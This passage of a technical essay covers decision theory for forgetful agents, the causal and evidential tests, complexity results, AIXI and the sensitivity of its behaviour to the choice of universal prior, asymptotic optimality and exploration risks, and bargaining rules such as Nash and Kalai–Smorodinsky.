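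Constrained time consistency is sometimes stricter than self-consistency, because it lets the agent reconsider what she would do at points her plan never reaches. Suppose the trader can stay at home and earn 8, or drive to the first of the two junctions she can tell apart. Staying at home is self-consistent if she expects to turn right twice after setting out, because that would earn only 6. It isn't constrained time consistent, because her plan never takes her to the junctions, so she can also change what she would do there and earn 10 by setting out and turning left twice. Setting out to turn right twice fails too, because she could earn more at home, so the only constrained time consistent plan is the best one, which is to set out and turn left twice.

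This depends on how much she can earn at home. If she earned 5 by staying there, setting out to turn right twice would be constrained time consistent again. So even an option she never takes can affect how many policies are left.

### Three conditions on the same function

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, show that three of the tests in the table correspond to three standard conditions in optimisation. They group situations that the agent can't tell apart into information sets. A policy assigns a probability to each action at each information set. The expected payoff U is a polynomial in these probabilities, such as 16q² − 12q + 6 for the trader.

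An ex ante optimal policy is a global maximum of U. The other two conditions come from evidential and causal decision theory, which differ on what an agent should assume when it considers changing an action. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should take the change as evidence that it does the same every time it is in that information set, while under causal decision theory it should assume that the change affects only the present occasion.

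Each theory also needs a rule for beliefs. Generalised thirding counts visits to intersections, which is how the driver arrived at 0.6, while generalised double halving counts whole trips. If the driver plans to exit with probability 1/3, double halving assigns a third of the probability to trips that end at the first exit and splits the other two-thirds equally between the two intersections. The probability that the driver is at the first intersection is then 2/3.

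The belief rule has to suit the decision theory. If the driver changed only his present action but used the belief of 2/3, continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would abandon the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also show that halving can lead an agent to accept losing bets. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent makes one decision or two. At each decision, someone offers a bet that gains $1.10 if there is one decision and loses $1 if there are two. Halving gives each case a probability of 1/2, so the agent accepts every time. It gains $1.10 in total if there is one decision and loses $2 if there are two.

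Tewolde and colleagues therefore pair evidential decision theory with halving, and causal decision theory with thirding. A policy passes the evidential test if and only if no change to its probabilities at a single information set would increase U. It passes the causal test if and only if it is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of U, meaning it meets the first-order conditions for a maximum when the probabilities can't be negative and must sum to one.

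The link between the causal test and the first-order conditions is that the slope of U with respect to the probability of an action equals

(expected number of visits to the information set) × (expected payoff of taking the action on one visit).

To see why, suppose the trader raises q by a small amount ε. The first part of her payoff changes from 10q² to 10q² + 20qε + 10ε². The term 20qε is the sum of the effects of changing each turn separately. The term 10ε² appears only when she changes both turns, and it is too small to affect the slope. The causal test changes one turn at a time, so it also leaves out this term.

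Every ex ante optimal policy passes the evidential test, and every policy that passes the evidential test passes the causal one. Neither statement holds in reverse. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses among L, C and R in one information set, which it may visit twice, and between X and Y in another. Its expected payoff is

5·P(L)·P(R)·P(X) + P(R)·P(Y).

The policy "C, then X" earns nothing. It passes the causal test, because the agent needs both L and R to earn the 5 and can't get both by changing a single action. It fails the evidential test, because switching to an even mixture of L and R would earn 5/4. The policy "R, then Y" earns 1 and passes both tests, because changing the rule in either information set alone doesn't help. But it isn't optimal, because the agent could earn 5/4 by changing both rules.

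If there is only one information set, a policy that passes the evidential test is always optimal. The test leaves the trader one policy when the junctions look alike but three when she can tell them apart. Telling them apart lets her plan differently for each junction, but it also means that she checks each plan separately.

### How hard it is to find each kind of policy

For an agent with perfect recall, a computer can find an optimal policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Tewolde and colleagues show that for a forgetful agent, even deciding whether some policy achieves at least a given payoff is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can get as close as we like to the best payoff either.

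One proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. A clause might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The proof turns this problem into a game in which chance picks a clause and the agent has to give a value to each of its three variables. The agent knows which variable it is assigning, but not which clause chance picked. It earns 1 if its values make the clause true and 0 otherwise. It can be certain of earning 1 if and only if a single assignment makes every clause true, so finding the best policy solves the original problem.

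Finding a policy that passes the causal test is probably easier, since a computer can search for one by following the slope of U upwards. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an approximate one is as hard as any problem in CLS, a class that covers searches of this kind. The problem also belongs to CLS in games where we can easily calculate a minimum for how often the agent visits any information set it reaches at all. In these games, it can't be NP-hard unless the classes NP and co-NP are the same, and most computer scientists think they are different.

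Finding a policy that passes the evidential test can be harder. Under the same assumption as before, there is in general no efficient way to get arbitrarily close to one. But the evidential and causal tests are the same if the agent never visits an information set twice on one path.

A computer may find a self-consistent policy that is still a poor one. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any policy that passes the causal test earns at least a given amount. The researchers ask whether the relative ease of finding such policies is a reason to use the causal test for some purposes. It may be, but someone who uses the test for that reason may have to accept a policy like the one that earns the trader 6 instead of 10.

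### Agents that others predict

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the causal test to an agent whose choice other people predict. Their first example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the clear one.

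Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes, since the agent's choice can't change what is already in them. But suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. Leaving the clear box gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if the agent is real, for an average gain of $499,500. Causal decision theory now recommends leaving the clear box, which is the ex ante optimal policy.

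Cooper and colleagues ask when beliefs of this kind can make causal decision theory compatible with the ex ante optimal policy. The answer depends on how the behaviour of the other person or predictor varies with the agent's policy. If the relationship is a polynomial of a suitable form, we can describe the other party as running a fixed number of simulations of the agent. If it is continuous, we can approximate it with a series of such descriptions. If it is differentiable, we can choose simulations that match it near the agent's actual policy. In the polynomial and differentiable cases, the policies that causal decision theory permits always include the ex ante optimal ones but may include others.

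One of their examples shows how this happens. Dorothea and her twin Theodora each have to decide whether to testify against the other. Dorothea gets 3 if both stay silent, 5 if only she testifies, 0 if only Theodora does, and 2 if both do. Theodora makes her decision twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to stay silent each time with probability

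F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is the result we would get if, each time, Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea therefore gives a probability of 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. Her expected payoff is 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p), and three values of p meet the first-order condition:

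| Probability that Dorothea stays silent | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The best policy is to stay silent with a probability of about 0.88, but always testifying is also self-consistent. If Dorothea always testifies, all three simulations testify too, so if she is one of them, switching to silence wouldn't change the majority. If she is the real Dorothea, staying silent would lower her payoff by 2. She therefore has no reason to change her choice, even though a different policy would give her more.

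Even this partial agreement can fail when the relationship is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues report that in some such cases, no reasonable rule for the agent's beliefs about where it is will always make causal decision theory compatible with the ex ante optimal policy.

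## A case in which every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality ruled out some of the trader's policies, such as tossing a coin between ice cream and umbrellas. But it may not rule out any if she has to allow for enough different worlds.

Suppose a traveller makes two turns, each left or right, and each of the four possible routes leads to a different village. Only one village has a market, and she doesn't know which, so there are four possible worlds. She earns 1 if she reaches the market and 0 if she doesn't. She learns nothing on the way, so she can only choose among the four routes, and each earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other three.

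If she chooses her route at random, her average payoff in each world is the probability that she takes the route to that world's market. These four averages add up to 1 for every policy. A policy that dominated another would have a higher total, so all four routes and every mixture of them are Pareto optimal.

With equal weights on the four worlds, every policy scores 1/4. If she puts 0.97 on the world where the market is at the end of left-left and 0.01 on each of the other three, left-left scores 0.97 and every other policy scores 0.01. If she put the 0.97 on a different world, a different policy would score highest.

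Pareto optimality becomes useful again if she can exclude some worlds. If she learns that the market is in one of the two villages on the left, turning right first earns nothing in either remaining world, and both left-hand routes dominate it.

### An agent that allows for every computable world

AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, excludes almost no possible world. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each world is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward given everything that has happened so far. A policy's payoff in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

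AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If the shortest program for environment ν is K(ν) bits long, the weight on ν is 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI follows a policy with the highest weighted payoff. No program can compute its choices exactly, but researchers use it as a theoretical model of a very capable agent.

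The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The definition of the prior therefore starts from a fixed universal machine, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) makes explicit. A universal machine is an idealised computer that can run any other computer's programs, given a translator. There are infinitely many universal machines, and each gives its own weights.

Every weight is positive whichever machine we use, so AIXI is Pareto optimal, as is any policy that scores highest under strictly positive weights. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's account of AIXI, gives this result and describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

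### Why no policy dominates another

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal in this class too. Suppose some rival dominates a policy π. The rival must earn more than π in at least one environment, so there is a history that both policies can produce, after which they take different actions and the rival does better. Say that they take these different actions at step k. We can now build an environment that works as follows:

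1. Before step k, it produces the observations and rewards in that history, whatever the agent does.
2. If the agent takes π's action at step k, it pays a reward of 1 at every step from then on.
3. If the agent takes any other action at step k, it pays 0 at every step from then on.

Both policies earn the same reward before step k. From then on, π earns the maximum and the rival earns nothing. The rival does worse than π in this environment, so it doesn't dominate π.

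For example, suppose the reward at step t counts for 1/2ᵗ and the policies take different actions at step 3. The rewards from step 3 onwards are worth 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4, so π earns 1/4 more than the other policy.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". A program can simulate one even if no program can compute π, because the simulator needs to store only one finite history and one action. Buddy environments have finitely many hidden states, so the theorem still holds if we consider only environments with that property.

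Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to policies that randomise. Suppose both policies are certain to reach the history, but π then takes some action with probability 0.7 and the rival takes it with probability 0.6. An environment that rewards this action gives π an advantage of 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025.

Rohin Shah's construction fitted a utility function to whatever an agent did. In this theorem, the agent's goal is always to maximise reward, and we instead fit an environment to its policy.

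### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

Since Pareto optimality excludes no policy, AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on its weights. Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky or malicious choice of universal machine, which determines those weights, can make AIXI perform very badly.

The first example applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps, each with two possible actions. The construction starts with an ordinary machine and adds m bits to the start of every program. Each added bit determines whether the new machine swaps the two actions at the corresponding step before running the original program.

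Suppose the original program rewards the trader for turning left-left. The two added bits determine whether the new program rewards left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right. All four versions have the same length and therefore the same weight, so every route scores equally. The same happens with every other program, so every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

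Their second example, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any policy π that a program can compute. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this permanent loss of reward "hell". They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply all the original weights by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. (The weights may sum to less than one, because only their proportions matter.)

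Suppose ε is 0.01. While AIXI follows π, the probability that departing from it leads to hell is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The expected reward from departing is therefore at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if departing would otherwise guarantee the maximum reward. AIXI therefore follows π as long as the expected reward from π is above 0.01.

Experience doesn't correct this, because the threatening environment and the original mixture predict the same observations as long as AIXI follows π. Their relative weights therefore don't change. AIXI could test the threat only by departing from π, which it judges too dangerous.

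The resulting behaviour can be very poor. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI can stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, when guessing at random would get half of them right. If it has to choose repeatedly among several slot machines, it can stay with any machine that pays something on average. (An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune in the prediction task, because a threat about later rewards doesn't affect it.)

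These priors are close to being supporting weights for any policy. For any computable policy and any positive margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's payoff is within that margin of the policy's payoff in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, at least for the histories it can reach.

Leike adds a prior that disables AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only policies with a proof that they don't overestimate their own reward. The prior is based on a machine that runs each program normally but also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would report an impossible reward of 2 if it found one. This never happens if arithmetic is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any policy.

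### Balanced Pareto optimality and a measure of intelligence

Hutter also proposed balanced Pareto optimality, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents as more demanding than the ordinary kind. A policy π meets it if, for every rival ρ,

Σ w(ν)(V(π, ν) − V(ρ, ν)) ≥ 0,

where w(ν) is the weight on environment ν, V(π, ν) is the payoff of π in ν, and the sum is over all environments. The rival may do better in some environments, but these gains can't outweigh its losses elsewhere.

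Moving the rival's terms to the other side shows that π has the highest weighted payoff. In the trader's case, every route is Pareto optimal, but with a weight of 0.97 on one village, only the route to that village is balanced Pareto optimal. Balanced Pareto optimality rules out more policies because it includes a set of weights.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same weighted payoff as a measure of intelligence, which they understood as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Leike proves that a policy has the maximum Legg–Hutter intelligence if and only if it is balanced Pareto optimal. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses its prior.

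If AIXI's prior differs from the one used in the measure, its score can be almost anything. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure based on another machine. We can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is to turn left. We give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where turning left first leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts by turning right scores at least 0.999. Under a suitable prior, even a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

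Once we choose a machine, the measure does rank policies. But Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because the theory gives no basis for choosing the machine.

### Why prediction is less sensitive

The same kind of prior works much better for prediction. Suppose someone guesses a sequence one bit at a time, seeing the correct bit after each guess. They weight every program that could produce the sequence by its length, and guess the bit with more weight behind it. After a wrong guess, they discard every program that predicted that bit, which removes at least half of the remaining weight.

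If the true program is 10 bits long, it starts with a weight of 1/1,024. After ten wrong guesses, the total remaining weight is at most 1/1,024, so there can't be an eleventh. On another machine the program might be 15 bits long, which would allow five more wrong guesses. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of wrong guesses, because one translator works for every program.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) states the general relationship. If M_U(x) and M_V(x) are the weights that machines U and V give to a string of bits x, there are positive constants c and C such that

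c·M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C·M_U(x)

for every x. Researchers in the field therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and prove theorems that hold for all of them.

A bound like this doesn't determine what an agent should do. The trader takes the first route if her weights on the four villages are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the second if they are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, although no weight has changed by more than a factor of two. A predictor can get its first prediction wrong for the same reason, but it receives the correct answer whatever it predicts. AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but may never learn what rewards another policy would have received.

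Leike and Hutter note that even the bound for prediction allows every guess to be wrong if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than the number of guesses.

### Allowing fewer environments

One response is to exclude environments in which a mistake can be permanent. Leike gives an example of two such environments. In the first, turning left at the start leads to a reward of 1 forever and turning right leads to 0 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Whichever way the agent turns, after a million steps it is a million points behind the best policy in one of them. If it tosses a coin, it is half a million behind on average in both.

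Leike calls an environment recoverable if the loss caused by earlier mistakes shrinks to zero over time. In a recoverable environment with suitable discounting, if an agent's expected payoff approaches the best available from its current position, its average loss per step relative to the best policy tends to zero.

But recoverability doesn't make Pareto optimality more selective. We can change the buddy environment so that it rewards π's action only at step k and gives no reward afterwards, whatever the agent does. Earlier mistakes then can't affect reward after step k, so the environment is recoverable. In the example with discounting, π still gets 1/8 more reward than its rival. As long as every step has positive weight, every policy is Pareto optimal in a class that contains all these environments.

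The prior has less influence in a narrower class of environments, the ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Hutter showed that an agent with a prior over finite environments in this class eventually performs optimally, whatever positive weights the prior gives them, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. If it only ever looks a limited distance ahead, a dogmatic prior can still keep it stuck in suboptimal behaviour.

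Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that assuming ergodicity rules out danger, because it implies that the agent can recover from any mistake. An agent designed on this assumption may explore recklessly in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

### Asking for good performance in the long run

Another response is to replace Pareto optimality with asymptotic optimality, which requires that, in every environment, the gap between the agent's expected payoff and the best available from its current position shrink to zero. Of the several versions, the strong one requires this with probability 1, while the weak one requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero. Neither refers to a prior, and Leike concludes that, of the objective criteria he considers, only asymptotic optimality is nontrivial.

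AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau found that an agent like AIXI eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and stops exploring. Suppose it can always earn 1/2 per step, and exploring has so far led only to long stretches without reward. After it stops exploring, a path to a reward of 1 per step may open, but the agent never finds it and from then on earns 1/2 less per step than it could.

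Other agents pass some version of the test by exploring more. A Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then picks again. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn enough. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq passes the strong version in every computable environment if it looks only a limited distance ahead, but the paper leaves open whether a more far-sighted agent can.

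Exploration can lose an agent a lot of reward. Suppose an agent has 100 pulls and 101 levers, an instance of a case that Leike describes in general form. The first lever always pays 0.99. One of the other 100, each equally likely, pays 1, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. An agent that maximises its expected reward pulls the first lever every time and scores 1 point less than the best policy. An agent that uses Thompson sampling, choosing afresh after each pull, tries the other levers until it finds the best one, and loses about 50 points on average.

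Exploration can also leave an agent permanently trapped. An asymptotically optimal agent has to investigate possible traps, because they might contain something valuable. Once it falls into a trap where no action earns any reward, all actions are equally good, so whatever it does from then on is optimal.

Suppose no policy can get close to the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any event will then either happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or become permanently inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to bring about its own destruction, which they count as being incapacitated.

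They propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor do its exploring. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to defer to it. This guarantee is weaker, and it depends on having a competent mentor.

Asymptotic optimality also doesn't constrain behaviour over any finite period. An agent could turn right a million times before starting to learn and still be asymptotically optimal. The condition excludes AIXI, but it permits Thompson sampling and any version of it that acts differently for the first million steps.

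### Looking for a natural machine

The bad priors come from machines that nobody would build for ordinary purposes, so a natural machine might give reasonable weights, but "natural" is hard to define. One proposal is to start with a familiar reference machine and accept only machines for which short programs can translate to and from it.

This excludes some bad machines but not all of them. Leike and Hutter calculate that translating from the reference machine to a dogmatic one takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 7 bits if ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the translator has to include a description of π, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. The proposal also requires someone to choose the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by looking for a stable set of probabilities over all machines, based on how easily they simulate one another,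 but found that none exists.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the prior. It says that giving simpler environments exponentially more weight is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory supports it from first principles. It also treats AIXI as the upper bound on Legg–Hutter intelligence. Both claims are compatible with Leike and Hutter's results, because a general argument for preferring short programs doesn't determine which machine to use when measuring their length, and AIXI is the upper bound only when the intelligence measure uses the same prior as AIXI.

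### Work in 2025 and 2026

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) correctly states that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever behaving optimally, and that additional exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can help. Some recent papers still overstate AIXI's guarantees. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), for example, states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if the true environment has a positive prior probability. Orseau's result contradicts this, since AIXI gives every computable environment a positive prior probability.

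*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with more general utility functions over histories, so the designer has to choose a utility function as well as a machine. An optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that uses its own past to predict the total reward that would follow each action, without modelling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but at each step it has a small fixed probability of choosing an action at random.

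Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best available payoff. No deterministic policy can do this for margins below 1/4. The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true probabilities of its future rewards, which depend on how AIQI behaves.

The random choices carry the same danger as other kinds of exploration. Suppose AIQI has two actions, one of which permanently ends all reward, and it chooses at random 2% of the time. It has at least a 1% chance of taking the fatal action at every step, and at least a 63% chance of having taken it within 100 steps. It would still meet Kim and Lee's condition, because no policy can earn any reward after the fatal action.

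## What must be added to select one policy

AIXI does not determine a policy until someone chooses a universal machine. The trader faces the same problem, even with only three loads and two kinds of weather to consider. After ruling out the dominated policies, she still needs a prior or some other rule to choose among the rest.

### Priors from symmetry

An old rule for choosing a prior gives equal weight to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart. If the trader knows nothing about the weather, swapping the words "rain" and "sun" doesn't change her information, so it shouldn't change her weights. Only p = 1/2 meets this condition, and at p = 1/2 she loads some of each.

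The rule requires a list of possibilities, and more than one list may be reasonable. Suppose she will trade for three days. She might treat all eight sequences of wet and sunny days as equally likely. Or she might give each possible number of wet days (0, 1, 2 or 3) a probability of 1/4, split equally among the sequences with that number. Both priors treat rain and sun alike and the three days alike.

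The two priors lead to different choices once she has seen some weather. Suppose the first two days are wet. Under the first prior, a third day of rain is as likely as a day of sun, so p is still 1/2 and she loads some of each. Under the second, three wet days have a probability of 1/4, and two wet days followed by a sunny one have a probability of 1/12, so p is now 3/4 and she packs umbrellas. After n wet days in a row, the second prior gives rain a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession, while the first still gives 1/2.

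Someone who holds the first prior can never learn from the weather. This is a reason to reject the prior only if we already believe that past weather is a guide to future weather, and that belief does not come from symmetry. The first prior would be correct for tosses of a coin known to be fair.

### Priors from simplicity

Another rule gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, as the universal prior does. It allows learning because it favours regular patterns, but it requires a language in which to measure description length.

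Suppose it has rained from Monday to Wednesday, and the trader considers only two hypotheses, that it rains every day or that it rains until Wednesday and is sunny afterwards. In her usual language the first takes 3 bits and the second takes 7. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/128, or 16 to 1, so she gives rain on Thursday a probability of 16/17 and packs umbrellas. In a language with a short word for "wet until Wednesday and sunny afterwards", the lengths could be swapped. She would then give rain a probability of 1/17 and pack ice cream.

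The evidence so far fits both hypotheses equally well. Thursday's weather will eliminate one of them, but she has to load the van first.

### Planning for the worst case

The cautious trader from earlier uses no weights and picks the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff, which is C. Mixing in some A would lower her payoff in the rain, and mixing in some B would lower it in the sun, so no other policy guarantees as much.

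This picks a policy without picking a prior, because C is optimal for every p from 1/3 to 2/3. Statisticians call a prior least favourable if it minimises the best available score. The trader's best score is 7 throughout that range and higher outside it, so every prior in the range is least favourable.

The rule assumes she can compare levels of utility between worlds. Suppose the market starts refunding a fee on sunny days, which is worth 5 to her whatever she loads. If she had a prior, the refund would add the same amount to every load's score and wouldn't change her choice. Under the rule, it does. The loads now earn (1, 15), (10, 6) and (7, 12), and the best guarantee is about 8.67, which she gets by choosing B with probability 5/9 and C with probability 4/9, so she carries more umbrellas on average than before the refund.

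A trader can avoid this by minimising her largest regret, where regret is the difference between what she earns and the most she could have earned in that world. Her largest regret is 9 for A, 9 for B and 3 for C, with or without the refund, so she chooses C in both cases.

Regret depends instead on which options are available. Suppose she could also hire a huge ice cream stall, which would earn 17 in the sun and lose 30 in the rain. She doesn't hire it, but its availability adds 7 to the regret of every other load if it is sunny. She can now minimise her largest regret by choosing A, which is all ice cream, with probability 7/9 and C with probability 2/9, whereas without the stall she would choose a mixed load.

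### Bargaining from a fallback

Now suppose the two columns of the table are the payoffs to two parties who have to agree on A, B, C or a mixture. Maximising the smaller payoff picks C, and so does maximising the equally weighted sum. If we divide the second party's utilities by 10, maximising the sum picks B instead, as we saw, and maximising the smaller payoff picks A.

Rough comparisons of utility may be enough. C has the highest total as long as one unit for either party is worth between half a unit and two units for the other. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that people can make such comparisons. For example, few would dispute that someone who is healthy and safe is better off than someone dying of haemorrhagic fever. He finds that even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the choice to relatively small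 parts of the Pareto frontier.

Nash bargaining maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. It doesn't require comparing one party's utility with another's, because changing one party's units multiplies every product by the same number and so doesn't affect the choice.

We saw that the rule picks C if the fallback is (0, 0). Suppose instead that the second party could get 6 without a deal, so the fallback is (0, 6). If they choose C with probability t and A otherwise, their payoffs are (1 + 6t, 10 − 3t), and the product of their gains is

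(1 + 6t)(4 − 3t) = 4 + 21t − 18t².

The product is highest at t = 7/12, where the payoffs are (4.5, 8.25) and the product is 10.125, compared with 4 for A and 7 for C. Mixtures of C and B have a lower product than C because they reduce the second party's small gain too quickly.

The second party therefore gains 1.25 from its better fallback, getting 8.25 instead of 7. A smaller improvement might have gained it nothing, since the rule still picks C for any fallback from (0, 0) to (0, 3.5). Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that parties may have a reason to exaggerate their fallbacks. If the second party had a fallback of 0 but convinced the first that it was 6, it would get 8.25 instead of 7.

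The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, like Nash's, does not depend on the units of utility. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its fallback. Here the maximum gains are 7.5 for the first party and 4 for the second, and the rule picks about (4.35, 8.32), where each party gets 58% of its maximum gain. Under Nash's rule, removing options the parties would not have chosen leaves the result unchanged. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not satisfy this axiom, but it ensures that a party never loses when the available options improve for it in certain ways. The parties would have to choose between these axioms before they could agree on a payoff.

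Gupta, Murthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, propose a procedure that needs even less information from the parties. A mediator learns only the direction in which each party would most like to move from the current proposal. Under certain assumptions, including smoothness, the procedure converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions for Pareto optimality. But each party's preferred direction is the one of steepest improvement, which depends on how we measure distance between proposals, so someone has to choose that measure.

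### Weights that come after the choice

We can calculate the supporting weights from the Nash solution. Changing the two payoffs by small amounts d₁ and d₂ changes the product of the gains, 4.5 × 2.25, by about 2.25d₁ + 4.5d₂. At the Nash solution, no available change makes this sum positive. The supporting weights are therefore in the ratio 2.25 to 4.5, or (1/3, 2/3), and each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain.

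We could not have found the solution from these weights alone, because A, C and all their mixtures tie under them. If the parties built a machine to maximise this weighted sum, it might choose A and give the first party 1 instead of 4.5.

In the comments on abramdemski's essay, Jessica Taylor objected that weights can rationalise a choice even if they did not generate it. She added that the objection also applies to Bayesianism, since a policy can fit a prior even if the agent found the policy in some other way. abramdemski replied that he basically agreed and would like to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the comparison with bargaining would suggest.

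A later comment in the discussion suggests that bargainers with different ideas of fairness may do well to accept a result below the Pareto frontier. Suppose both parties get nothing without a deal, and the second thinks C is fair but the first insists on B. The second could agree to B with probability only 0.69. Insisting would then give the first an expected 6.9, less than the 7 it would get from C, so it would have no reason to insist. If it insisted anyway, the payoffs would average (6.9, 0.69), which C dominates. That result doesn't maximise any positively weighted sum of the two payoffs, but a party that always accepted B as better than nothing would give the other a reason to demand it.

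Taylor's objection also matters in practice. Critch observes that choosing weights selects only a flat part of the frontier, and that some points on it may leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal. If the first party could get 3 without a deal, it would reject A, although the weights (1/3, 2/3) allow A. Critch suggests altering the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves. Each point on the frontier would then be the only one that scores highest under its weights, but the parties would still have to choose a point.

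### Utilities on a common scale

One way to make equal weights meaningful is to first put everyone's utilities on the same scale. If each party's worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1, then A, B and C become (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2/3, 2/3). C has the highest total, 4/3, while A and B each total 1. Dividing the second party's utilities by 10 no longer changes the result, because the rescaling cancels it.

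Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives this procedure from six axioms for groups whose members each have their own prior and utility function. A rule must turn any combination of members' preferences into group preferences, and the group must also maximise expected utility. Brandl proves that only one rule satisfies all six axioms. The group's prior is the average of its members' priors, and its utility function is the sum of their utility functions, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Both the average and the sum exclude members who are indifferent between all options.

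Two axioms do most to exclude rival rules. The first, restricted monotonicity, applies when a group is indifferent between two options and one member is indifferent to everything. If that member comes to prefer one of the options, and agrees with the group's earlier beliefs about how likely each option is to lead to each outcome, the group should then prefer it too. Together with three mild axioms, this makes the group's beliefs a weighted average of its members' beliefs and its utility a weighted sum of their utilities. Each member's weights can still vary, but only with that member's own preferences.

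The second axiom is the independence of redundant acts. Suppose that for every option outside some set, there is an option in the set that all the members like exactly as much. The outside options are then redundant, and the group's ranking of the options in the set must not depend on the members' preferences about the outside ones. Adding this axiom turns each member's weights into fixed numbers, one for beliefs and one for utility, though these may still differ from person to person. Only the last axiom, anonymity, makes the weights the same for everyone, by requiring the rule to treat all members alike. A group that didn't accept anonymity would need another way to set its weights.

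Even with all six axioms, someone has to decide what counts as an outcome. Suppose the list of outcomes also includes an unavailable lottery win, worth 91 to the second party and 1 to the first. The second party's scale now runs from 1 to 91, so its payoffs from A, B and C become 0.1, 0 and about 0.07. The totals become 0.1, 1 and about 0.73, and the group switches from C to B.

The rule can also choose an option that its members like less. In an example from Brandl, option f leads to outcome a in one state and b in another, while option g leads to c in both.

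| | Probability of first state | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
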